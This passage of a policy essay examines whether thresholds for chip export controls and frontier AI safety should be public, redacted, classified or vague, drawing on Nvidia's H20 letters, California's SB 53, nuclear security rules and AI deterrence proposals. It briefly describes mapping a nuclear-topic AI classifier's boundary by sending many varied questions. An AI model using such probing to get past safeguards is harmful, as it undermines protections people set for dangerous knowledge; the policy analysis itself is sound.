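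Withholding the names of the weak algorithms also caused Bitcoin's price to fall sharply, although the companies had not said that its cryptography was affected. Bitcoin uses digital signatures to show who may spend the coins, and holders could not tell from the statement whether the algorithm behind those signatures was among the weak ones. Anyone who knew would have had a large advantage over everyone else in that market.

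## Private letters, redactions and classified lists

Defenders could act on the cryptography warning without knowing which algorithms were weak, but a company has to know a limit to comply with it. The company's customers, employees and shareholders may need to know the limit too.

### Letters to individual companies

The Commerce Department uses "is informed" letters to tell companies privately that they need an export licence. The method is at least two decades old. By 2004 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was warning exporters of high-performance computers that it might individually inform them of a risk that a buyer would use a machine for weapons work, and that they would then need a licence.

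In April 2025, the legal basis for private letters about AI chips was paragraph (b) of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. BIS could require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction if it saw an "unacceptable risk" that the item would be used in or diverted to a Chinese supercomputer or another listed use. It could impose the requirement by amending the published regulations or by notifying companies individually. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or somebody acting at that official's direction, could give individual notice, and they had to confirm any oral notice in writing within two working days.

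On April 9, 2025, American officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Major Chinese cloud companies were still expecting deliveries by the end of the year, according to Potkin and Mo, in *Nvidia kept some China customers in the dark*, and Nvidia's own sales team in China apparently did not know either. Nvidia had taken $18 billion of H20 orders since January. On April 14 officials added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed it the next day in a securities filing, warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, and saw its shares fall about 6% in after-hours trading. (The charge turned out to be $4.5 billion, according to NVIDIA (2025).)

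The restriction had stayed secret for six days. American companies must report some kinds of major event within four business days, and April 15 was the fourth after April 9. Even without a deadline, Nvidia could hardly have withheld an expected loss of that size from investors. The Commerce Department confirmed the restriction only after Nvidia's filing. Its spokesperson said that it covered the H20, AMD's MI308 and their equivalents, as Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. AMD made a similar filing and expected charges of up to $800 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*.

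Nvidia's filing also revealed much of the test. It said the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Anyone could look up those figures. More exact numbers came out within days, when the Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese customers which of its chips would need a licence. The limits were 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB/s for the two together. Intel had reason to be specific, because its customers needed to know what they could still order.

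In August 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had a new chip for China, the RTX6000D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. That is 0.14% below a limit BIS had given companies in private letters, and closer than the H20, L20 or L2 came to the published limits. Keeping the limit private did not prevent bunching, because the company that received the letter also designed the chips.

Using letters let BIS act faster. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), thought the agency had probably chosen them for speed and to prevent stockpiling while it worked out a new policy. A rule that took effect immediately would have stopped shipments just as well, but officials would have had to write it first, and a rule with a delay would have prolonged the rush to order H20s. The six days of secrecy added little, since Nvidia needed a licence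 from the first day.

The contents of an earlier letter became public even faster. On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and H100 to China and Russia. Mejia (2022), in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, quotes Nvidia's filing from five days later, in which the company said the requirement also covered future chips that matched or exceeded thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100" in both peak performance and chip-to-chip communication.

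The word "both" was the most useful part of the October 2022 rule to a chip designer, and it was public more than five weeks before the rule. Nvidia later said that the A800, the version of the A100 with slower links, had gone into production in the third quarter, so the company may have started work on it in response to the private notice, before BIS published anything.

Letters to several companies are harder to keep secret. In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered at least a handful of equipment makers to stop certain shipments to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Freifeld reported this for Reuters about a week later, on the word of two people familiar with the matter. If each of five recipients had a 10% chance of leaking in a given week, the chance that at least one would do so is:

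1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Beijing probably learned more from that leak than it would have from a published threshold. A performance limit shows which products worry a government, but these letters revealed that American officials believed the two plants might make China's most advanced chips. Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali described one of them, Fab 6, on its website as a 28- and 22-nanometre plant. The site did not mention the other, 8a, which Freifeld's sources believed was still under construction. China could compare the American belief with the truth and look for whoever had supplied the information.

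Companies complain that letters are unfair as well as secret. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) quotes trade lawyer Nancy Fischer, who said a company might receive a letter while its competitor did not. The competitor could then keep selling a similar product to China, unless it knew the buyer would use it for a purpose the regulations already restricted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, objected that the 2022 letters stopped sales before BIS announced its rules.

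Outsiders have few ways to examine these decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Freedom of Information Act Program* page lists the records the agency publishes, including advisory opinions and charging letters to suspected violators, but not "is informed" letters. In court disputes over export enforcement, the government can show classified evidence to the judge without the other side present, under the procedure in the bureau's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020). Congress has slightly better access. Troutman Pepper Locke explains that, for certain licence applications, the Export Control Transparency Act gives legislators the names of the applicant and end user, the product and its value, subject to a confidentiality provision.

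BIS turned its 2022 letters into published rules within weeks, so the public could read and dispute them. Freifeld notes that this has not always happened under the Trump administration. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant licences for the H20. The public therefore learned from the company, not from a regulation, both that the H20 required a licence and that officials had agreed to grant licences.

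### Redactions in published documents

Disclosure laws for AI developers require a company to publish a document but allow the company to remove parts of it, so readers know that something is missing.

Under California's SB 53, companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to ZwillGen. Pandectes also lists compliance with other laws as a permitted reason. A company that redacts something must publicly describe the kind of information removed and the reason, and must keep the original for five years. It can keep the explanation short if a fuller one would reveal the secret.

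The thresholds that large developers must describe have no special protection from redaction. A company could publish its definition of a dangerous capability and remove the test score that marks it, if one of the permitted reasons applied. The company is the first to judge whether one does. The state attorney general can sue over a violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, but California does not routinely receive an unredacted copy to compare with the public one.

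The permitted reasons for redaction cover both what Bostrom calls enemy hazards and what he calls competitiveness hazards. Removing a question about growing a pathogen keeps it from people who might use the answer, while removing a training technique keeps it from competitors. The public has a much stronger interest in reading about competitiveness hazards. Readers can tell the two kinds of redaction apart only if the company labels each one separately, instead of giving one general note about "trade secrets and public safety".

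Some information goes to the state of California but not to the public. The bill originally required developers to publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. Amendments replaced that duty with confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The critical safety incident reports sent to the office are exempt from public records requests (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The office or the attorney general may share these reports with legislators, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

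Since outsiders cannot test internal models, confidentiality keeps something valuable from competitors. It also removes the only regular public account of those models' dangers.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a stronger check on redaction. Developers could remove information from the public version to protect safety, trade secrets or privacy, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. Later amendments, agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul, brought the act, including its redaction rules, much closer to California's law.

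European officials see more, at least from companies that have signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a safety and security report before they put a model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. They may not redact that report unless a national security law requires it. They publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary may omit sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

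| Regime | What the public may not see | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Redacted passages, internal-model risk summaries and individual incident reports | Internal-model summaries and incident reports; no routine unredacted framework |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Redacted passages | On request, a copy with only federally required redactions |
| EU Code of Practice | Whatever the published summary leaves out | The full model report, unless national security law requires redactions |

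The European code is voluntary, and ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that a company can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. For signatories, though, the European arrangement deals with the most obvious problem of redaction, which is that a company redacting its own document has an interest in what readers think of it.

Even a redaction that hides every word can give information away. Suppose a model's danger score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and companies publish scores below 50 but redact the rest. A reader who sees a redaction will guess 75, the average of the hidden scores. A company whose score is 60 would then look safer if it published, so it does. Once every company with a score up to 60 publishes, readers will guess 80 for a redacted score, and a company at 70 has a reason to publish too. If this continues,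 only the companies with the worst scores will still redact, and readers will be able to infer a bad score from a redaction.

A company can prevent this by redacting the same item whatever the result. Intelligence agencies do the same when they refuse to confirm or deny that a programme exists, whether or not it does. But the company can then never publish a reassuring score, even when publishing would help it. The example also assumes that readers know why a company redacts, but Anthropic could redact METR's evidence for commercial reasons that had little to do with how alarming it was.

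Redactions have kept information secret better than letters have so far, partly because few people outside the company need the redacted text. Chip customers have to know which chips they can order, but an AI company's customers can use a model without knowing its score on a biology test. Legislators who want the redacted text must ask for it, as the House of Commons committee did with Anthropic.

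### Classified tests and annexes

Governments can protect the most dangerous tests by classifying them, and officials or contractors who reveal them may go to prison. The published text of President Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI instructed the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. A classified annex covered other matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Foreign readers could see which agencies were testing for which dangers, but not the questions or the scores that would cause alarm.

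The best-described case concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains the American arsenal, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting. Anthropic's engineers needed to block dangerous conversations without knowing the secrets that made them dangerous, so the agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with them. Anthropic used the list to train a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the nuclear weapons questions in a test on artificial conversations, with no false alarms.

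The government kept the reason for the threshold secret but gave the company warning signs it could use to enforce it. Somebody who stole the warning signs would learn which topics the government watches, but not the weapons knowledge behind them. A user can still partly map the boundary by sending many slightly different questions and seeing which ones the model refuses. But such a system should detect repeated probing on nuclear weapons, so finding the boundary this way is riskier than reading a chip's data sheet.

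Britain's AI Security Institute has been fairly open about what it withholds. In early 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential in case developers or others manipulated the tests, and would publish only selected results. That May it released results for five models from leading companies, identifying them only by colours. Readers could learn roughly what the best models could do in chemistry, biology and cyberattacks, but not which company had made each model.

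Hiding the names protected the companies from comparison by their competitors, but it also meant that nobody could use the results to decide which company to trust. The institute has named models in other work. In November 2024 it and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Americans used the public LAB-Bench questions for the biology section, so outsiders could repeat that part of the work, which they can't do with a private test.

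Outsiders know less about the US government's new voluntary review of frontier models. No pass mark from a classified AI test seems to have become public in either country. These tests are easier to keep secret than chip limits because a small group of vetted people can run them, and a company can receive the result without having to tell shareholders the questions. Secrecy would be harder to maintain if a bad result stopped a major release, since investors would want to know why.

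### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

The Pentagon has already tried keeping a whole list of thresholds secret. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Defense Department to identify technologies whose export would significantly improve another country's military. The department drew up its Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980 and revised it every year. The list was meant to guide the Commerce Department's separate, legally binding list of export controls.

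The full list stayed secret until November 1984, when the department published it. Halloran (1984), in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs*, quotes the memorandum that came with it. Officials wrote that secrecy had "hindered the utility and application" of the list and had raised "unjustified fears" among academics and the public about how much it covered. They also hoped that publication would help people who wanted to restrict the flow of technology to the Soviet bloc voluntarily. (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits the government for Congress, dates the list's first publication to 1980. This probably refers to an outline that appeared in the Federal Register.)

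Both problems came from a mistake about who needed to see the list. Without knowing what counted as critical know-how, a university laboratory could not avoid publishing it and a manufacturer could not warn its sales staff about it. People who had not seen the list could imagine that it covered nearly everything. That fear may have been partly reasonable, since the published version had 20 categories of know-how, from semiconductors to undersea systems, and included artificial intelligence.

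The Pentagon withheld technology for cryptography and nuclear power from publication, along with the military reason for each item. A Soviet reader could learn that the United States wanted to protect a special coating for satellites, but not which satellite needed it or what would happen without it. While the department was becoming more open about the names of technologies, it was becoming stricter about releasing details of how they worked. At about the same time, it issued a directive against releasing technical information that it thought would help Soviet forces, even if the information had previously been available.

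Soviet collectors were already seeking Western technology before the American list appeared. In 1981 and 1982 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, handed over thousands of pages about the Soviet effort to acquire it. The American government published an account of that effort in 1985. Soviet ministries and weapons designers sent requests to the Military-Industrial Commission, which combined them, set priorities and arranged funding. The commission then assigned the requests to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. Most of the documents they collected were unclassified.

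The requests thus started with what Soviet designers lacked, and the system was running while the American list was still secret. A copy of the list could have helped the commission choose between requests or notice something the designers had missed. But the collectors had enough targets without it, so four years of secrecy probably hurt American exporters and scientists more than it hurt the KGB.

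Secrecy had not made the Pentagon's list precise either. In 1982, while the list was still secret, GAO found that the Commerce and State Departments and private industry worried that it was too vague for everyday export decisions.

The list improved little in the following decades, when it had public and restricted versions. GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) reports that 9 of its 20 sections had not changed since 1996, although the department aimed to update all of them every four years. More than a third of the officials who had to check updates said they lacked the technical knowledge to do so, and a quarter did not read them. The programme's managers assumed that officials who did not respond agreed with the updates. The electronics section still listed microprocessors as militarily critical at performance levels that the Commerce Department no longer controlled. The Air Force had told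 its staff in 1996 not to use the list for export decisions.

This kind of decay is one of the strongest arguments against hidden thresholds. A chip company losing sales to an obsolete limit in a public rule would quickly complain, but fewer people with a reason to object can see a hidden limit. Publishing a version of the list did not keep it up to date, however, because the list had no legal force of its own. Manufacturers lost nothing directly when an entry was wrong, so they had little reason to campaign for a correction.

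The department then doubled the budget to $4 million a year and updated every section at least once, but it cut the funding again and stopped updating the list in 2011. In March of that year it took the public version off its website because of the danger of relying on outdated information, according to GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013). The public list had existed for 26 years, and its removal was not a response to a foreign government using it. The restricted version stayed online with a warning.

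GAO also found that users wanted different amounts of detail. Officials who protect American weapons from reverse engineering needed more exact parameters, but said the department would have to classify a list containing them. The Defense Security Service, which tracks foreign attempts to acquire American technology, was content with broad categories. Export officials in the Pentagon's technology security office relied instead on its 50 engineers and an informal network of specialists. They thought these experts were a better guide to fast-moving technologies than any written list.

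Secrets are easier to protect when experts hold them than when they are written in a list with more than 500 data sheets, and experts keep up with their fields. A manager of the list objected that the department would have no record of the experts' decisions and no assurance that they applied the same standard each time. Even an exporter with a security clearance would have had no written explanation of why officials had treated two similar products differently.

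### The design basis threat

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more durable way of dividing a threshold into public and protected parts. Nuclear power plants must be able to defeat a "design basis threat", the attack that their guards have to prepare for. The published regulations describe this threat in general terms. The attackers are well trained, willing to kill or be killed, and may have help from an insider. They may use automatic weapons, explosives, boats, vehicle bombs or cyberattacks.

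The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not publish how many attackers a plant's guards must defeat or how large a bomb its barriers must withstand. It gives those details to plant operators as "safeguards information", a legal category that is unclassified but carries penalties for disclosure. An attacker who knew that guards were preparing for a certain number of people could bring a few more. Unlike most readers of an AI compute threshold, such an attacker could use the number directly and would have trouble finding it elsewhere.

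Security managers at dozens of plants have to know the details of the requirement, many more people than received the Hua Hong letters, but they have less reason to talk. Every operator faces the same basic requirement, so none loses sales to a rival with gentler terms. The number of guards at a plant gives an outsider only a rough idea of the attack the plant is preparing for, whereas Nvidia advertises the bandwidth of its chips. The requirement also changes slowly and rarely forces a company to announce a sudden loss.

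The public part is detailed enough for outsiders to challenge. When the commission revised the threat in 2007, critics could see that the published terms did not include an attack from the air, and they wanted plants to be ready for one. The commission refused, saying that the armed forces and aviation authorities were responsible for that danger. Opponents took it to court and lost in 2009, but they could not have brought a sensible case at all if the threat had been entirely secret.

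The commission also tests whether each plant meets the part of the standard that the public cannot read. At least once every three years, a mock attacking force tries to defeat the plant's guards, so the commission does not have to rely on the operator's word.

The public can't judge whether the hidden numbers are high enough. GAO's auditors, who had access to them, reviewed an earlier revision in 2006 and found that the commission's staff had first proposed including certain weapons, then removed some of them after the nuclear industry objected. GAO concluded that this made it appear that the commission had based the threat partly on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than on an assessment of what terrorists might do.

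## Whether vaguer thresholds trade accountability for security

Nuclear plant operators prepare for exact numbers that the public never sees. A rule-maker can also avoid giving adversaries an exact threshold by publishing a phrase such as "meaningful help" or "unacceptable risk" and deciding what it covers only when a case comes up.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call an exact command a rule and an open-ended one a standard. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes them by whether their content is set before people act, by lawmakers, or afterwards, by a court or agency. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because people have to predict what an official will decide and the official has to judge each case. People are also more likely to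 follow the law if they can easily look up what it requires in advance.

The cheaper choice therefore depends on how often the law will apply. Suppose a regulator would spend $5 million researching and writing a rule, or $500,000 writing a standard. If each case under the standard costs $100,000 more in legal work, the rule becomes cheaper after 45 cases. Companies ship advanced chips constantly, so an exact cap soon becomes cheaper. Developers release far fewer frontier models, so a standard looks better for judging what those models can do.

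Kaplow separates the choice between a rule and a standard from the question of how complicated a law should be. The limit on rented computing is a complicated rule, because operators have to add up "linked" data centres, while a duty to drive reasonably is a simple standard. If officials fix a number but keep it secret, they lose the flexibility of a standard, and anyone who doesn't know the number loses the guidance of a rule.

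Companies can exploit standards too. A developer could design a product so that safeguards are expensive to add, then argue that no reasonable company would have added them. Officials often know too little about the developer's costs to dispute this.

### When to announce what inspectors will check

Vaguer thresholds might still be worthwhile if they stopped companies from preparing only for what officials check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studied this problem using the example of police and speeding drivers. If the police announce which stretches of road they will patrol, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the police keep the locations secret, drivers slow down everywhere, unless patrols are so rare that drivers decide to risk speeding.

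An AI regulator could face the same choice. Suppose a company needs safeguards in ten areas, and the regulator can inspect only two and fines the company $1 million for each missing safeguard it finds. If the regulator keeps its choice of areas secret, each missing safeguard carries a 20% chance of a fine, for an expected cost of $200,000.

| Cost of each safeguard | Areas protected if inspections are announced | Areas protected if they are secret |
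|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 2 | 10 |
| $300,000 | 2 | 0 |

Secrecy works better for the cheaper safeguard than for the expensive one. Lazear similarly concludes that teachers should announce the exact requirements of school exams to students who find learning difficult, but can be less specific with more able students.

The regulator in the example could make secrecy work for the expensive safeguard by raising the fine above $1.5 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million, and a frontier developer's important safeguards probably cost far more than $200,000 each. Secret inspections there would therefore have to rely on something other than fines, such as fear of bad publicity.

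The example assumes that the company knows how many inspections to expect, cares only about its average costs and can't guess where inspectors will go. It also treats all ten areas as equally important. If one of them covered biological weapons, the regulator might do better to announce that it would always inspect that one.

In Lazear's model of speeding enforcement, drivers know the speed limit but not where the police are patrolling. The model therefore supports unpredictable tests much more than it supports hidden or vague thresholds.

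### When an opaque formula reduces gaming

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) considers a worker with two tasks. The employer wants effort on both, but the worker finds one task easier and only the worker knows which. Workers can game an incentive scheme when they know its terms, as some American law schools did when a magazine ranked them by a published formula. Some cut their full-time intake to raise the median test score, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

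In the model, if the employer publishes a formula that pays equally for both tasks, the worker does only the easier one. Ederer and colleagues prove that if pay rises linearly with measured performance, no menu of published formulas can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

The employer can instead announce two formulas, each favouring a different task, and pick one at random after the worker has chosen how to divide their effort. A worker who dislikes risk will do some of each task as insurance.

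For example, suppose effort on the harder task is 20% more costly, the worker's risk aversion is 2 on the model's scale, and a coin toss decides which one of the two tasks earns any pay, at a rate of 1 per unit of performance. The worker's best choice then satisfies:

Easier task + (1.2 × harder task) = 1 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 0.45

Easier task − harder task = ln(1.2) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.09

The worker puts about 0.26 units of effort into the easier task and 0.17 into the harder one. Under a published formula that produced the same total, the worker would put 0.45 into the easier task and none into the harder one. If the employer gives the more neglected task three times the weight of the other, the average benefit rises from 0.11 to 0.19.

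The employer has to pay the worker more for this improvement, to compensate for the risk. Opacity is not worth the extra pay if the employer already knows which task is easier, if the worker doesn't mind risk, or if the employer has little need for balance. It is also less attractive when performance is hard to measure, because the worker's pay then depends heavily on one unreliable score.

A regulator of AI companies would meet some of these conditions. Developers know better than officials which dangers are easy to test for, and the public wants protection from all of them. Companies also seem to dislike uncertainty, since Nvidia apparently slowed its H20 chip to avoid an unclear review. But capability tests are unreliable, which is a reason not to base a company's treatment on a few tests it can't predict.

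The employer in this model is also quite open, since the worker knows both formulas and the odds and has to wait only for the result of the coin toss. A regulator could similarly publish the subjects of twenty tests, then draw five of them after a developer had finished its model, in front of witnesses if necessary. Developers could not prepare only for the five tests drawn, and outsiders could still check that the regulator had followed its own procedure.

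### Who is gaming whom

Lazear's drivers, Ederer's worker, and chip makers all respond to rules that someone else wrote. But secrecy did not stop Nvidia from designing a chip to fit the limit in the Commerce Department's private letters.

Each AI company with a safety framework writes its own threshold, chooses the test and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold, so keeping the threshold vague gives the company more room to game it. Malicious users learn little from a threshold's wording, so vagueness could hinder them only slightly.

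### Red lines between states

A government can also use a threshold to threaten another government, which then has to know what the threshold is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened to give the rival overwhelming power. It proposes a system of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

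As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything), so it would sabotage the project, and the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The paper distinguishes the prediction that this will happen from the claim that it would be the safest way to proceed.

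Deterrence of this kind seems to need a clear threshold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says red lines should be clear, communicated and possible to monitor, and gives the example of training a model with a certain level of cyber ability. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, adds that a rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing the line.

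With a clear line, a rival also knows how far it can safely go. MIRI warns of "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. Suppose a rival can take ten steps towards fully automated AI research, gaining 1 from each, and would lose 20 if sabotaged. If it knows that the seventh step will trigger sabotage, it stops after the sixth. If it thinks the trigger is equally likely to be any step from the fifth to the ninth, it stops after the fourth, because the fifth would bring an expected loss of 4 for a gain of 1.

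Ambiguity makes the rival stop two steps earlier here, but only because the rival believes the threat. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that anybody would carry out the threat, it would take all ten steps whether the line was vague or exact. A vague line, unlike an exact one, could also lead to a conflict that neither side wanted, if the rival sincerely believes the trigger is the ninth step when it is really the fifth.

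Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence does not require exact red lines. They point out that American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might draw a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, since a hostile state could have many other reasons to leave the grid alone. But Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to influence anyone, and they want states to clarify their positions through continuing talks and, if those fail, through limited early acts of sabotage.

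Their main red line is a large fleet of AI systems developing the next generation without human involvement. MIRI objects that progress towards this will be gradual, and that the final stage may come too quickly for a rival to respond. Events have supported the first point. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would find this harder to measure from outside.

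Other critics doubt that states could detect a threshold being crossed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal's supporters acknowledge. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that states might not be able to tell who had carried out an attack. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence. More exact wording would not solve any of these problems.

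Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections would make finer distinctions possible. MIRI finds this circular, because a state would need to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections, but would need inspections to know when to threaten it. MIRI prefers earlier thresholds that are easier to observe, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering them in data centres. These would be easier to enforce, but would delay useful AI as well as dangerous AI.

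In deterrence, the adversary is the only reader who must understand the threshold. A government could explain the threshold privately to the adversary and tell its own citizens nothing, but it could hardly justify that secrecy by saying that disclosure would help an adversary who already knows the threshold.

### What vagueness costs

Vague thresholds can be hard to enforce, because people are entitled to know what the law requires before officials punish them. In 1995 an American appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of an unclear rule on toxic chemicals, but cancelled a $25,000 fine against General Electric because the company lacked fair notice of that reading. A regulator that deliberately leaves a threshold unclear may be unable to punish the first company to cross it.

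Enforcement is also likely to be uneven. Officials can be stricter with a company they distrust, and companies that judge themselves can reach different verdicts on similar models. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) describe Google's report that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks and might reach the critical level within months. They welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next. Another developer with the same result could have interpreted its own wording more generously and disclosed nothing.

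Uncertainty also affects careful companies the most. A cautious exporter abandons lawful sales and a cautious developer delays a harmless model, while a bolder competitor interprets the same phrase in its own favour. When companies do less than the law allows, security may improve less than it appears to, because they were probably not the ones the rule-maker was most worried about.

Vaguer thresholds weaken accountability mainly because outsiders can't prove that a company broke a commitment. If Anthropic's original policy had promised only "timely" testing, for instance, nobody could have shown that its late evaluations missed a deadline.

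However, exact wording also has a serious drawback. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from frontier AI companies and universities. The interviewees were divided on red lines for automated AI research, and even supporters saw problems. One said that the more concrete a red line was, the more "decoupled" it became from the danger it was supposed to prevent. A model might pass every test on a published list and still be dangerous.

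Another participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a fair description of a compute trigger, which misses dangerous small models but applies the same threshold to every company.

Many of the sceptics preferred transparency, including compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. The sample was small and not random (182 people received invitations), so the interviews are better evidence of the arguments researchers make than of how many hold each view. Reporting also needs a threshold to determine which companies must report and when. But a badly placed reporting threshold does much less damage than a badly placed ban, so a government can accept one that is exact but rather crude.

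### Public lines with private tests

A company could publish its threshold but keep the test questions secret. Lazear's model supports this arrangement, and secrecy also reduces the risk that the questions end up in training data. But the company could choose an easy test, or change the pass mark after seeing the score.

To prevent this, the company could deposit the questions and pass mark with an outside body before testing starts. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of them, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but would no longer match if anyone changed them. Anyone later allowed to see the test could use the hash to check whether the company had altered it, though neither method would show whether the test was any good.

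Belfield suggests that a company could also publish other information before training, including the capability level it expects the model to reach, which internal and external teams will test it, and how many weeks they will have. Anyone could later compare these statements with what happened. A competitor could learn something from the expected capability level, but very little from knowing that outside testers would have six weeks. Belfield also proposes sharing some details only with governments. For example, a company could tell the public that it considers its security sufficient, but tell only officials which protective measures it uses.

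This is probably the best basic arrangement for capability thresholds. It is less useful for chips, where exporters need to know the test, and for compute triggers, where the test is mostly arithmetic.

### Reviewers who see the evidence

If the public can't see the evidence, an independent reviewer can examine it and publish a conclusion. Newman and colleagues point out that governments do not let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of their own products' safety. They want independent bodies to help choose AI thresholds as well as check compliance, and they do not consider an industry group independent if almost all its money comes from the leading developers.

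Illinois will be the first American state to require such reviews. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster. Until then, access to developers' private evidence will depend mostly on agreements like the one between METR and Anthropic.

An audit can't make up for a vague promise. If a company promises in its framework to take "appropriate" measures, an auditor can confirm that it held meetings and wrote reports, but will struggle to show that the measures were inadequate. Audits are most useful when the public threshold is specific and only the evidence is secret. Auditors also need some protection from the companies they review, which may pay them, control their access and decide whether to invite them back.

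They also need employees who are willing to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI showed that this is not assured. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that all three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the stated problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

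Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide who was right. A company can have good reasons to discipline somebody who mishandles secrets, even if that person shared them with a trusted reviewer. But the three researchers also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If other employees came to the same conclusion, they might tell reviewers less, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

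A company could reduce this risk by agreeing with its reviewer in advance on what staff may disclose, through which channel, and who settles disagreements. Employees would then know the rules beforehand. A law requiring audits could also protect staff who answer an auditor's questions honestly.

### Delayed publication

Some secrets lose their value quickly. A technique that gives a developer an advantage may be common knowledge a year later, and the date of a training run stops being sensitive once the model is on sale. A company could therefore wait a fixed period and then publish the evidence it had redacted. California already requires developers to keep the unredacted originals for five years, so a later law could require their release within that time without making companies store anything more.

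The delay before redacted material is published has to depend on what the material is. Twelve months might be enough for most commercial information, but instructions for growing a pathogen will be just as dangerous in ten years. Someone would have to separate the two kinds of material when the company first redacted the document, because a company deciding later would be tempted to call everything dangerous.

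Delayed publication lets historians, courts and voters judge a decision, but it comes too late to prevent it. If a company releases an unsafe model in January, evidence published the following January can only help assign blame. Even so, the prospect of publication may make managers more careful, especially if they expect to still hold their jobs by then.

### Anti-avoidance clauses

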